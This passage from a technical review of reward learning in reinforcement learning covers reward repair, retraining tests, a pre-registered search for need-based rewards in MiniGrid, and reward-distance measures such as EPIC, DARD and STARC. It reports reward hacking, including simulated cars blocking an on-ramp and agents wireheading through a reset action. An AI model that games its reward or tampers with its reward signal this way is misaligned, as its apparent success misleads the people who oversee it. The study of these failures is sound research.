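Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a flawed reward that a person wrote and use preferences to learn a correction:

$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s').$$

In a highway simulation, for instance, the written reward is the average speed of traffic, and self-driving cars trained on it block the on-ramp so that nobody can merge and slow them down. The method compares this behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. The training objective keeps g close to zero for both behaviours in a pair if the written reward ranks them correctly. Otherwise, the objective favours lowering the reward of the worse behaviour over raising that of the better one.

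The researchers cite McKinney and colleagues' result as their reason for a retraining test. They trained new policies with three random seeds on the repaired rewards for highway traffic, pandemic restrictions and insulin dosing. With the original number of training steps, the new policies were near-optimal on all three tasks. With more steps, the policies did as well or better on traffic and the pandemic, but they eventually got worse on insulin dosing when training went on much longer than it had during the repair.

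Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that it is probably best to train a new policy for as many steps as the repair used. This is sensible, but it means that passing the test at one training budget is little evidence that a reward would pass at a larger one. A stronger learning algorithm could cause the same problem as longer training, since either can make the agent more likely to find behavior that the reward overrates. The check covered only repaired rewards, so it doesn't show whether they hold up better under retraining than rewards learned from scratch.

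### Why not just keep the sampler?

If the sampler does the task, one could keep the sampler and discard the reward. McKinney and colleagues accept this for anyone who needs only a passable policy in the exact training environment. But they argue that such a method shouldn't count as learning a reward, because the reward is then just an aid for training a policy. This part of their reply is about what to call the method, so someone who only wants a working robot can ignore it.

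Their practical argument is stronger. People may later want to use the reward to train a policy with a more powerful algorithm or a different network, or for the altered agents and environments described in the previous section. The sampler's success is no evidence that the reward will work in those cases.

Ibarz and colleagues' results give the objection some support. They saw no sign that training the agent and the reward together is itself a problem, and continued feedback closed the loopholes. Someone with a judge available could train each new agent the same way, with fresh comparisons. But this requires more labels each time, and a good result would be evidence for the reward and the judge together. A developer who plans to hand over a finished reward still needs the retraining test.

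### Telling a bad reward from a failed learner

The test requires a known task reward, but people mostly learn rewards from preferences when they don't have one. Researchers therefore use benchmarks with a built-in score and hide it from the agent. Christiano and colleagues had no such score when they taught a simulated robot to do backflips, so they could only watch the result. People could still compare clips of the relearner with clips of the sampler. That would reveal a large drop in performance but not measure it, and each check would need new labels as well as another full training run.

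A poor score can also come from the learning algorithm. Scoring both agents by the frozen reward as well as the task reward helps to tell whether it did. If the relearner gets more learned reward than the sampler but less task reward, it has optimized the learned reward successfully and the reward is wrong. The collapsing Atari scores have this pattern. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) similarly reports that the learned rewards consistently scored the policies trained on them above policies trained on the true reward, although the policies trained on the learned rewards did far worse at the task. Some of the reward models that failed to produce good policies had predicted over 99% of held-out preferences correctly.

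If the relearner gets less of both rewards than the sampler, it has failed to maximize the learned reward. The reward's optimal policy might still be fine, and the agent may just need more time or better exploration. Sapora and colleagues distinguish *effective* retraining, which eventually reaches a good policy, from *efficient* retraining, which reaches one quickly. They searched for a potential-based shaping term that maximized the area under the training curve. They measured this area using the learned reward because the method has no access to the true one. Agents did markedly better with this term. Since shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, at least part of the earlier shortfall came from slow or stalled learning.

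HalfCheetah could belong to either case, because the published curves show only task reward. McKinney and colleagues' explanation is that the reward guides beginners poorly, in which case the relearners would also fall short on the learned reward. That failure would be partly due to the reward, not just the algorithm, because a reward that works only for an agent that can already run is bad to learn from, even if its optimal policy is perfect.

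## A pre-registered test on a new task and with a loophole

In McKinney and colleagues' retraining tests, new agents trained on the same task that had produced the reward. Metoyer went further and, after a search had picked a reward, trained new agents on it in two other settings. Some trained in a task that played no part in the search. Others trained in a familiar task with a shortcut that let them collect the learned reward without doing anything useful.

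Metoyer also *pre-registered* the study by posting the predictions, the statistical tests and the rule for picking a winner in a public repository on 28 October 2026, before the first search run. Metoyer therefore couldn't choose the most flattering comparison afterwards.

### Four needs and twelve numbers

Each candidate reward gives the agent four needs, one each for new views, pickups, drops and toggles of a door or box. A need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts every episode at 0.5. Need k grows by gₖ per step and falls by sₖ when its event happens (eₖ = 1). The reward is the drop in a weighted total:

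$$h_k' = \text{clip}(h_k+g_k-s_k e_k,\;0,\;1),\qquad V(h)=\sum_k w_k h_k^2,\qquad r=V(h)-V(h').$$

The clip keeps each need within its range. The twelve numbers in the search are a weight w, a relief s and a growth rate g for each need. Agents train on the task reward plus r.

In the reward that eventually won, picking up an object has a weight of 0.632 and a relief of 0.633. The first pickup empties the need and gives the agent a reward of 0.632 × 0.5² ≈ 0.16. That need never refills, so later pickups in the same episode give no reward. The first drop is worth about 0.24 and the first toggle about 0.10. Only the need for new views refills, which takes about 258 steps from empty to full.

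Without discounting, the rewards over an episode add up to V at the start minus V at the end, by the same cancellation as in potential-based shaping. Unlike shaping, this reward can change which policy is best, because the final V depends on what the agent did. But the winning reward has only positive weights, so no episode can yield more than the starting V of 0.64.

### Two searches with equal budgets

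The two training tasks are DoorKey, where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal square, and UnlockPickup, where it must unlock a door and pick up an object behind it. The held-out task is a small version of the Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor*, where the agent must again pick up an object behind a locked door, but first has to find the key in another room.

A fixed rule excluded candidates for the held-out task that were too easy or nearly impossible for agents without a learned reward. Three of the four candidates failed, and the fourth just passed, with a best baseline area of 0.053 against a required minimum of 0.05.

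The first search method, CMA-ES, draws ten candidates at a time from a normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards those that scored best. It ran for 12 generations. The second method tested 120 random candidates from a list that Metoyer had fixed beforehand. Agents trained with each candidate on both tasks, using three seeds per task, where a seed is a number that sets a run's random choices. The 240 candidates took 1,440 runs. Agents then trained with the top three candidates from each method on ten new seeds per task, which took another 120 runs. The 1,560 runs, each about two million steps long, cost roughly $22 in total for cloud computing.

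A candidate's score was the mean training-curve area of its six search runs. If an agent fails every episode up to some point and succeeds in every one after it, its area is the share of training left at that point. An area of 0.84 would then mean reliable success after 16% of training, or about 320,000 steps. An area of 0.46 could mean that the agent succeeded reliably from just past the halfway point, or that it improved slowly and never became reliable.

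### Why the best search scores were too high

| Found by | Candidate | Search score | Score on new seeds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 92 | 0.707 | 0.587 | −0.120 |
| CMA-ES | 113 (winner) | 0.692 | 0.596 | −0.096 |
| CMA-ES | 94 | 0.676 | 0.497 | −0.179 |
| Random search | 57 (winner) | 0.610 | 0.632 | +0.022 |
| Random search | 116 | 0.584 | 0.626 | +0.042 |
| Random search | 103 | 0.510 | 0.619 | +0.108 |

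By search score, every CMA-ES finalist beat every random-search finalist. On new seeds, the order reversed. The drop in the CMA-ES scores fits *selection bias*: the candidate with the highest score usually owes part of it to luck. If Ŝ(r) is the noisy score of reward r, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_r \hat S(r)\big]\;\ge\;\max_r\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat S(r)\big].$$

In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) point out that a researcher can raise the best score by testing more candidates, without improving anything. This bias grows when each candidate gets fewer runs. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that with ten seeds or fewer, the bias is several times larger when researchers choose settings separately for each environment than when they choose one setting for all environments.

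The drop is about as large as expected. A search score from three seeds per task has a standard error of about 0.057, judging by how much the winning reward's results varied in the final evaluation. The best of 120 equally good candidates would on average score about 0.15 too high, or 2.6 standard errors. The three CMA-ES finalists' scores fell by between 0.10 and 0.18.

Selection bias should have inflated the random-search scores too, yet all three rose on the new seeds. Metoyer suggests that these seeds may have been easier for that group, since the two groups had different ones, but didn't test this. The bias was probably smaller for random search, which could explain a smaller drop but not a rise. CMA-ES concentrates on similar candidates, so its top scorer is the luckiest of many good ones. Metoyer estimates that only about one random candidate in 16 has the features that seem to matter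 most, which leaves seven or eight good ones. If eight candidates were equally good, the highest score among them would be only about 0.08 too high.

*Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba, 2026) shows the risk of searching with only one seed. Four search methods looked for the best way to change the weights of three bonuses during training. On an easier version of Key Corridor, two of the four winning schedules then scored zero on seven of ten seeds. Their average return was 0.266, while agents trained on the task reward alone averaged 0.871.

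Tuning a learning algorithm carries the same risk. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, used an automatic tuner to choose PPO's settings for a simple control task in which lower scores are better. Settings that scored 71 on the seed used for tuning averaged 341 on ten new seeds. When they tuned on five seeds instead of one, the result on new seeds was worse, at 465. They recommend always keeping separate seeds for testing.

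Metoyer's re-evaluation follows that advice, but it was also used to choose the winner from three finalists, so its scores can still be slightly too high. The final evaluation used a third set of seeds. Across the three sets, the combined score on the two training tasks went from 0.692 to 0.596 to 0.593 for the CMA-ES reward, and from 0.610 to 0.632 to 0.581 for the random-search reward. The CMA-ES reward scored higher on the first and third sets, and the random-search reward scored higher on the second.

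### Results on the new task

For the final evaluation, Metoyer trained 20 new agents per task on each of five rewards. One baseline had only the task reward, and another added a small bonus for views that were new or rare in the current episode. The fifth reward came from *Satisfied, Not Solving*, where Metoyer had designed it by hand. The table gives the mean area, with the number of agents that solved the task in brackets:

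| Reward | Key Corridor (held out) | DoorKey | UnlockPickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES winner | 0.457 (4 of 20) | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) |
| Random-search winner | 0.298 (0) | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) |
| Novelty bonus | 0.064 (0) | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) |
| Task reward alone | 0.004 (0) | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) |
| Hand-wired reward | 0.768 (20) | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) |

The registered test pairs every agent trained on the CMA-ES reward with every agent from a comparison group, which makes 400 pairs, and counts how often the CMA-ES agent has the larger area. On the held-out task, the CMA-ES agent had the larger area in all 400 pairs against each baseline and in 329 of 400 against the random-search reward. All three results were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the comparison with random search had a p-value of 0.00015.

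On the training tasks, the CMA-ES reward beat both baselines but not the random-search reward. It was ahead of the random-search reward in 233 of 400 pairs in UnlockPickup (p = 0.19) but only 124 in DoorKey (p = 0.98). Metoyer had registered a one-sided test, which can't detect an advantage for the random-search reward. Testing in the other direction would give a p-value of about 0.02 for DoorKey, but nobody had predicted that result and the p-value isn't corrected for multiple tests. Each method contributed only one winner, so the study can't show which search method is better.

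The winning CMA-ES reward function gives a large reward for the first drop, while the winning random-search one slightly penalizes drops. This difference may explain part of the gap on the held-out task, because in Key Corridor and UnlockPickup an agent can carry only one object and has to put the key down before it can pick up the target. But among the random-search candidates, those with a positive weight on drops scored lower on average (0.105, against 0.171 for the others), so the evidence is mixed.

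The hand-wired reward did best on the held-out task, Key Corridor, but there it counted only picking up a key and opening the locked door, so it already specified which events mattered. In UnlockPickup, where it counted any pickup and any door change, the CMA-ES reward did much better. Metoyer suspects that the CMA-ES reward, which rewards toggling only once, does so in Key Corridor when agents toggle an ordinary door, before they reach the locked one. The hand-wired reward also differs in that all its needs refill, including the one for doors. Running it in Key Corridor with the general events would help to show whether its advantage came from the specific events or the refilling needs.

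Generalizing from this one success would be risky because all three tasks are small grid worlds from the same collection, and all involve a key and a locked door. The held-out task mainly adds more rooms and a search for the key.

### Area and solve counts disagree

By area, the CMA-ES reward's advantage on the held-out task is clear. By the number of agents that solved the task, it is 4 of 20 against 0 of 20, which falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. If four of 40 agents solve the task and the reward makes no difference, the chance that all four belong to the CMA-ES group is

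$$\binom{20}{4}\Big/\binom{40}{4}=\frac{4{,}845}{91{,}390}\approx 0.053.$$

A fifth solver would have lowered the p-value to 0.024. The p-value is the same against each of the three rewards that produced no solvers, although their areas range from 0.004 to 0.298.

An agent solves the task if its success rate is at least 90% at the end of training, regardless of its earlier performance. Suppose one agent's success rate climbs steadily from 0 to 89%, while another fails for the first 80% of training and then succeeds 95% of the time. Only the second solves the task, even though its area is 0.19 and the first agent's is about 0.45. Solve counts can also obscure differences between good rewards. In DoorKey, agents trained with the CMA-ES reward reached an area of 0.837 and those trained with the novelty bonus reached 0.603, but their solve counts of 20 and 17 don't differ significantly (p = 0.115).

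Patterson and colleagues recommend choosing the measure to fit the question. The area suits questions about performance during learning, and an average over the last part of training is better for finding out where an agent levels off. On the held-out task, there is strong evidence that the CMA-ES reward helps agents learn, but 16 of 20 agents fell short, so it would not satisfy someone who wants a dependable agent after two million steps. The search also selected rewards by area, so the winner can be expected to look better by that measure.

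### A button that resets the needs

MiniGrid, the collection these tasks come from, gives agents a seventh action called "done" that normally does nothing. For the loophole test, Metoyer changed it to set all four needs to zero, so that an agent pressing it at the start immediately collects the whole 0.64. Tampering with one's own reward signal like this is called *wireheading*. Metoyer trained 20 new agents on the CMA-ES reward in DoorKey with this action and 20 without it:

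| | Without reset | With reset |
|---|---|---|
| Mean area | 0.829 | 0.136 |
| Agents that solved the task | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Learned reward per episode | 0.592 | 0.637 |
| Share of steps spent pressing, end of training | 0.004% | 7.9% |

Metoyer had predicted the collapse from the reward's positive starting value. With the reset, agents also did worse than agents with only the task reward, whose area was 0.286. However, the two groups had different seeds, and Metoyer had not pre-registered a test of this comparison.

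An agent can earn more under this reward by solving the task than by ignoring it. An agent that never reaches the goal can collect at most 0.64 per episode, however often it presses. One that presses once and then reaches the goal in 20 steps gets about 0.64 plus a task reward of 0.97. For the hand-wired reward, *Satisfied, Not Solving* found a route to the goal on each of 200 DoorKey layouts that earned more than the maximum possible without solving the task. Even so, only 2 of 80 agents solved DoorKey with the reset, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

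The agents didn't press the button excessively either. They pressed it less often than an agent acting at random, which would press it on one step in seven, or 14.3%. Their behaviour stayed close to random, which suggests that they learned little.

A random agent presses the button within about seven steps. The needs for pickups, drops and toggles are then zero for the rest of the episode, so picking up the key or opening the door gives no learned reward. This explains why the reward stops helping, but not why agents do worse than with no learned reward at all.

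*Satisfied, Not Solving* offers an untested hypothesis for this. PPO rescales its learning signal within each batch of experience, and small, frequent rewards for pressing may obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal. In that study, 79 of 80 agents with the reset reached the goal at some point, half of them within about 27,000 steps, but very few learned to do it again. Both studies used PPO with nearly the same settings, so a different learning algorithm might do better. Metoyer's earlier study identifies the setting that encourages random behaviour as the most important one still to test.

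### Why selection gave no protection

During the search, the "done" action did nothing. Two reward functions that differed only in how much reward they would give for a reset would therefore have had the same expected score, so the search could not select for the safer one.

Selection probably made the problem worse. A reset at the start gives the agent a quarter of the sum of the four weights. Positive weights also make a reward useful, because they reward the agent for picking up keys and opening doors. Over all 240 candidates, those with a positive weight on toggling averaged 0.351 and those with a negative one averaged 0.075. By favouring positive weights, the search also favoured reward functions that encourage resets. The random-search winner would give about 0.18 for a reset at the start, but Metoyer tested only the CMA-ES reward, and only in DoorKey.

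Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the environments used for selection, along with more varied tasks. That would help against a reset button but not against an exploit that nobody thought of. For a known exploit, changing the environment may be enough. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, a penalty of 0.1 per press brought the number of agents that solved DoorKey from 1 of 20 back to 20 of 20, while a penalty of 0.01 brought it only to 3. The recovery at 0.1 was still incomplete, because the area was only 0.601, compared with 0.901 when there was no reset action.

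## Comparing rewards directly, without training an agent

Metoyer needed 1,560 training runs before the final evaluation began, for just two small grid worlds. A check that needs less compute would calculate how far a learned reward is from the task reward without training any agent. Researchers have proposed several of these distances since 2020. They can show that a reward specifies the wrong goal, sometimes within seconds, but they can't measure how quickly agents learn from it.

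### The case against trained policies

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) describes two ways in which judging a reward by the policy trained on it can mislead. If the learning algorithm fails, a good reward gets a bad score. A bad reward can also get a good score if the test environment doesn't expose its faults. For example, suppose people prefer outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on it correctly goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst outcome.

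Guarding against a failed learner multiplies the number of training runs. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) tested rewards with three algorithms, six learning rates, three exploration rates and ten seeds, for a total of 540 runs per reward. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, note that learning by trial and error can be unsafe in settings such as healthcare and driving. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that a purely empirical test cannot prove anything about a reward-learning method.

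The objection about failed learners is strong if the question is whether a reward describes the right goal. But someone looking for a reward that agents learn well from needs to know when an ordinary algorithm fails on it.

### How EPIC works

Gleave and colleagues' distance is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It is zero for any two rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping and a positive scale factor, since neither changes the optimal policies. The calculation has four steps:

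1. Choose the transitions on which to compare the rewards, for example by recording a policy that acts at random. Gleave and colleagues call this the coverage distribution.
2. Convert each reward R to a canonical form, which removes any shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

3. Compute the correlation ρ between the two canonical forms over the chosen transitions.
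4. Turn the correlation into a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

S and S′ are independent random states, and A is a random action. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the reward for every move out of state s, so it also lowers the average reward for leaving s by Φ(s). Subtracting that average therefore cancels Φ(s). The term with s′ cancels γΦ(s′) in the same way, and the last term only shifts every reward by the same constant. The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

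In an invented example, a corridor has squares 1, 2 and 3. The agent starts on square 1 and can move left or right, and the episode ends when it reaches square 3. The sparse reward is 1 for any move that ends on square 3 and 0 for all others, with γ = 0.9. The shaped version uses a potential of 0.9 on square 1, 1 on square 2 and 0 on square 3. On squares 1 and 2, the potential equals the best return the agent can still get.

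| Move | Sparse reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 (into the wall) | 0 | −0.09 | −1/3 |
| 1 → 2 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
| 2 → 1 | 0 | −0.19 | −1/3 |
| 2 → 3 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |

To check the last entry for the shaped reward, average over all three squares as possible destinations. The average reward is −0.097 for leaving square 2, 0.903 for leaving square 3, and 0.27 over all nine pairs of squares. The canonical form of the move from 2 to 3 is therefore

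$$0 + 0.9\times 0.903 + 0.097 - 0.9\times 0.27 \approx 0.667.$$

The two rewards look quite different, but their canonical forms are identical, so the correlation is 1 and the EPIC distance is 0.

EPIC can also detect differences that a training run would not reveal. In one of Gleave and colleagues' 3 × 3 grids, two rewards have an EPIC distance of 0.27 but the same optimal policy as long as every move succeeds. One of the rewards heavily penalizes a cliff beside the direct route, so a detour becomes worthwhile if the agent sometimes slips.

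### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove a bound on regret. Let π_A and π_B be optimal policies for rewards R_A and R_B, and let G_A be the expected return under R_A. Then

$$G_A(\pi_A)-G_A(\pi_B)\;\le\;\frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\;D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

This version requires finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1. K measures how well the coverage distribution covers the transitions that the two optimal policies produce. At every time step, K times a transition's probability in the coverage distribution must be at least its probability under either policy. If the coverage distribution gives zero probability to a transition that either policy can produce, no finite K exists and the bound does not apply.

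The constants are large. With three states, two actions, uniform coverage and γ = 0.9, K can be as high as 18, and the bound is 2,880‖R_A‖₂ times the distance. For the corridor's sparse reward, the bound at a distance of 0.01 would exceed the whole return. The theorem guarantees that regret vanishes as the distance goes to zero, but it gives little information about regret at the distances learned rewards actually have.

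### EPIC and the returns of trained agents

Gleave and colleagues therefore also compared distances with training results, using the maze from Fu and colleagues' test of AIRL. They trained nine agents on each reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. "Random" coverage comes from a policy that acts at random, and "mixed" coverage comes from switching between that policy and an expert.

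| Reward | EPIC, random coverage | EPIC, mixed coverage | Return, original maze | Return, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
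| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distance to the task reward is much smaller for the two good learned rewards than for the two bad ones. It is less informative about which good reward is better. In the altered maze, agents did best with the reward learned from preferences, even though it was the farther of the two from the task reward. With so few rewards, the table is better evidence that the distance can tell good rewards from bad than that it can rank them precisely.

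The AIRL rows also test retraining. The samplers that trained alongside those rewards scored −5.43 and −5.05, about as well as agents with the task reward. New agents trained on the same rewards failed, and the large EPIC distances would have been a warning sign.

Gleave and colleagues designed the "mirage" reward to be wrong in a way the distance would miss. It equals the task reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. A random policy rarely gets there, so the distance under random coverage is only 0.017, lower than for either of the good learned rewards. Trained agents exposed the fault because they were trained to maximize reward. The fault is the same kind of error as the single overrated square in McKinney and colleagues' grid world, and a distance can detect it only if the coverage includes the spot.

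EPIC's speed depends on the precision required. In a simpler task, a quick version took 17 seconds to make 25 comparisons among five rewards, and a more precise version took almost two hours. Gleave and colleagues estimate that training three agents on each of the five rewards would take about four hours.

All of this requires a task reward to compare with. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers distances especially suitable when a dataset includes the true rewards, but such datasets are rare outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest building one good stand-in for the task reward. If its distance from the task reward is 0.05, any learned reward is at most 0.05 farther from the task reward than from the stand-in.

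### DARD and impossible moves

The averages in EPIC's canonical form include moves that can't happen, such as a jump from square 1 of the corridor straight to square 3. This is harmless when a formula defines the reward everywhere, but a neural network's output for such a jump may be arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room, which no training data would resemble.

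Their distance, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model T of how the environment responds to actions. It changes only the canonical form:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big],$$

where S′ is now a state that the agent can reach from s in one step, and S″ one that it can reach from s′. Shaping still cancels. The last term can still include an impossible move, though. For the corridor move from 1 to 2, S′ can be square 1 and S″ can be square 3. Wulfe and colleagues accept this because such moves are at least close to possible ones.

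They compared both distances with the returns of trained agents in two simulated tasks. In one, the agent crosses a space full of bouncing balls, and in the other it controls a robot arm. The figures are averages over five repetitions, with random coverage:

| Reward | Balls: EPIC | Balls: DARD | Balls: return | Arm: EPIC | Arm: DARD | Arm: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0 | 0 | 9.61 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
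| Task reward with shaping | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Fitted to labels | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

In the ball task, EPIC rated the reward fitted to labels as almost unrelated to the task reward, although agents trained on the fitted reward did well. In the arm task, EPIC ranked the two learned rewards in the wrong order. DARD ranked them correctly in both tasks. But in the arm task, the DARD distances were 0.050 and 0.064, while the returns were 82.3 and 32.8, so DARD gave little indication of how much worse the second reward was.

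DARD assumes that the environment will respond to actions in the same way after deployment, so it lacks EPIC's protection against changes such as slippery floors. Wulfe and colleagues also found DARD unsuitable for Gleave and colleagues' maze. Each step in the maze is so short that all the moves from a given position have nearly the same reward, and small errors in the learned reward obscure the differences.

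Both distances also become less reliable when the data leave out many transitions. Nyanhongo and colleagues give an eight-state example in which every reward is a constant plus random shaping, so the canonical form should always be 0. With all transitions available, EPIC's estimate didn't vary. With about a third missing, its standard deviation was 2.84, and with 77% missing it was 7.36. They propose a distance that is less affected by missing transitions, but they mainly test whether it groups together rewards from the same agent, not whether it predicts how well new agents will perform.

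### STARC and the limits of earlier distances

Skalse and colleagues asked what a distance must satisfy to bound regret from both sides. Their STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distances remove two kinds of difference between rewards. One is shaping. The other is a change in how reward is divided among the possible outcomes of an action that leaves the average the same. If an action leads to two squares with equal probability, it makes no difference to any policy's expected return whether the rewards there are 1 and 0 or 0.5 and 0.5. One canonical form that removes both is

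$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'\sim T(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big],$$

where V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under some fixed policy π, such as acting at random. The result is then scaled to a standard size, and the distance is measured between the scaled versions.

The distance d is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. In general, for environments with finitely many states and actions,

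$$L\,d(R_1,R_2)\;\le\;\max_{J_2(\pi_{\text{new}})\,\ge\,J_2(\pi_{\text{old}})}\frac{J_1(\pi_{\text{old}})-J_1(\pi_{\text{new}})}{J_1^{\text{best}}-J_1^{\text{worst}}}\;\le\;U\,d(R_1,R_2).$$

J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected returns under the two rewards. The middle term is the largest loss in R₁ return from switching to a policy with at least as high a return under R₂, as a share of the gap in R₁ return between the best and worst policies. The positive constants L and U depend on the environment but not on the rewards. Any other distance with both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

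EPIC has neither bound. Suppose one reward gives 1 for reaching the end of the corridor and another gives −1, and both give 1,000 for the impossible jump from square 1 to square 3. If the coverage includes the jump, the shared 1,000 dominates the correlation, and the EPIC distance is at most about 0.001. But an agent with the first reward goes to the end of the corridor, and an agent with the second stays away from it. Gleave and colleagues' theorem still holds, because its bound is multiplied by the size of the reward, which here includes the 1,000. Skalse and colleagues argue that it is more informative to compare a loss with the range of returns that policies can achieve.

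The EPIC distance between two rewards can also be positive when they rank all policies identically in every environment, so it gives no lower bound on regret. DARD has no lower bound in some environments either, because impossible transitions can still affect it. It is not known whether DARD has an upper bound.

In randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions, Skalse and colleagues measured how strongly each distance correlated with regret over 49,152 pairs of rewards. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. They computed the optimal policies, so the correlations don't measure how well an agent would learn. In a continuous robot-arm task, they had to estimate the distance from samples. The estimates ranked five rewards sensibly, but the estimated distance between a reward and its shaped version was about 0.9, although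 the true distance is 0.

Nyanhongo and colleagues object that estimating V^π can take as much computation as learning a policy, which defeats the purpose of comparing rewards without training an agent. Skalse and colleagues think it takes little computation, since the policy π stays fixed. Either can be right, depending on the environment, but STARC needs a new value estimate for every reward.

For language models, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) also first standardizes reward models so that those that produce the same ordering of policies count as equal. It then compares the full distributions of their scores, because averages can hide differences among the highest-scoring outputs, which influence training more.

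### Low training error, high regret

A simpler check is to measure a learned reward's error on held-out data. Fluri and colleagues prove that a low enough error does guarantee low regret if the data cover every state and action. The trouble is how low it has to be. Suppose the average error is e and every state–action pair makes up at least a share p of the data. No single error can then exceed e/p, and the optimal policy for the learned reward loses at most

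$$\frac{2e}{p\,(1-\gamma)}.$$

With the numbers from the earlier example of an overrated square (e = 0.002 and p = 1/10,000), the bound at γ = 0.99 is 4,000. (K in the EPIC bound has the same role as 1/p here.)

Fluri and colleagues also show that, for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward can meet that level and still lead to high regret. This happens whenever some bad policy uses only state–action pairs that make up a tiny share of the data. Raising the reward to its maximum on those pairs makes the bad policy optimal but barely changes the average error. They find that similar problems persist when training penalizes a policy for moving away from a reference policy, as is common for language models.

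### A 2026 test on rewards written by language models

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares EPIC with training results on a larger scale. It covers *Eureka* and three similar methods, with ten searches per task on ten robot-arm tasks and four other control tasks. For each of five rounds, the researchers measured the EPIC distance between that round's best reward and the benchmark's hand-designed reward.

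On the robot-arm tasks, the distances were about 0.2 for three of the methods and 0.3 for the fourth, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Among these rewards, however, the distance did not predict the benchmark score. Their rank correlation was −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on the others, although it reached −0.4 or +0.4 on individual tasks. Further rounds did not bring the rewards closer to the supplied one either. Across 40 combinations of method and robot-arm task, the distance rose significantly in ten and fell in one.

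This result may not contradict Gleave and colleagues', because the two tests covered different ranges of reward quality. Gleave and colleagues compared near-perfect rewards with very bad ones, while the 2026 study looked only at rewards that had already won a round. The 2026 study also sampled transitions from a competent policy, so its distances barely measure how rewards differ in the states that agents visit early in training. The supplied reward is also only one way to train for the task. On the robot-arm tasks, agents are scored by success rate, and training on a reward quite unlike the supplied one can raise it.

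### Same distance, different learning speed

We can see what the distances leave out by putting a simple Q-learner in the corridor. Its Q-values all start at 0, and it always takes the action with the highest Q-value, choosing at random between ties.

The EPIC distance between the sparse and shaped rewards is 0, but the agent learns faster from the shaped one. With the sparse reward, every Q-value stays at 0 until the agent first reaches square 3, so it moves at random and takes six steps on average to get there. With the shaped reward, each wrong move gets a negative Q-value as soon as the agent tries it, while the right moves stay at 0. The agent therefore never repeats a wrong move, and it first reaches square 3 in 3.6 steps on average. Over all of training, it wastes at most three steps with the shaped reward, compared with an average of five with the sparse reward.

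If the sign of the potential is reversed, the distance is still 0 and moving right is still optimal, but bumping into the wall now gives +0.09 and moving back from square 2 gives +0.19. The learner has only a 1/4 chance of reaching the goal in its first episode. Otherwise it repeats one of these rewarded mistakes forever, unless it occasionally acts at random.

Agents trained on two rewards can perform differently even when the measured distance between the rewards is 0. In Wulfe and colleagues' bouncing balls task, both EPIC and DARD gave a distance of 0 between the task reward and its shaped version, but agents trained on the task reward averaged 9.61 and those trained on the shaped version averaged 12.0.

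Leaving out the canonical form doesn't solve the problem. If we correlate the raw rewards over the four possible moves in the corridor, the distance from the sparse reward is 0.49 for the helpful shaping and 0.04 for the harmful one. The shaping that traps the learner appears almost identical to the sparse reward because the large reward at the goal dominates the correlation.

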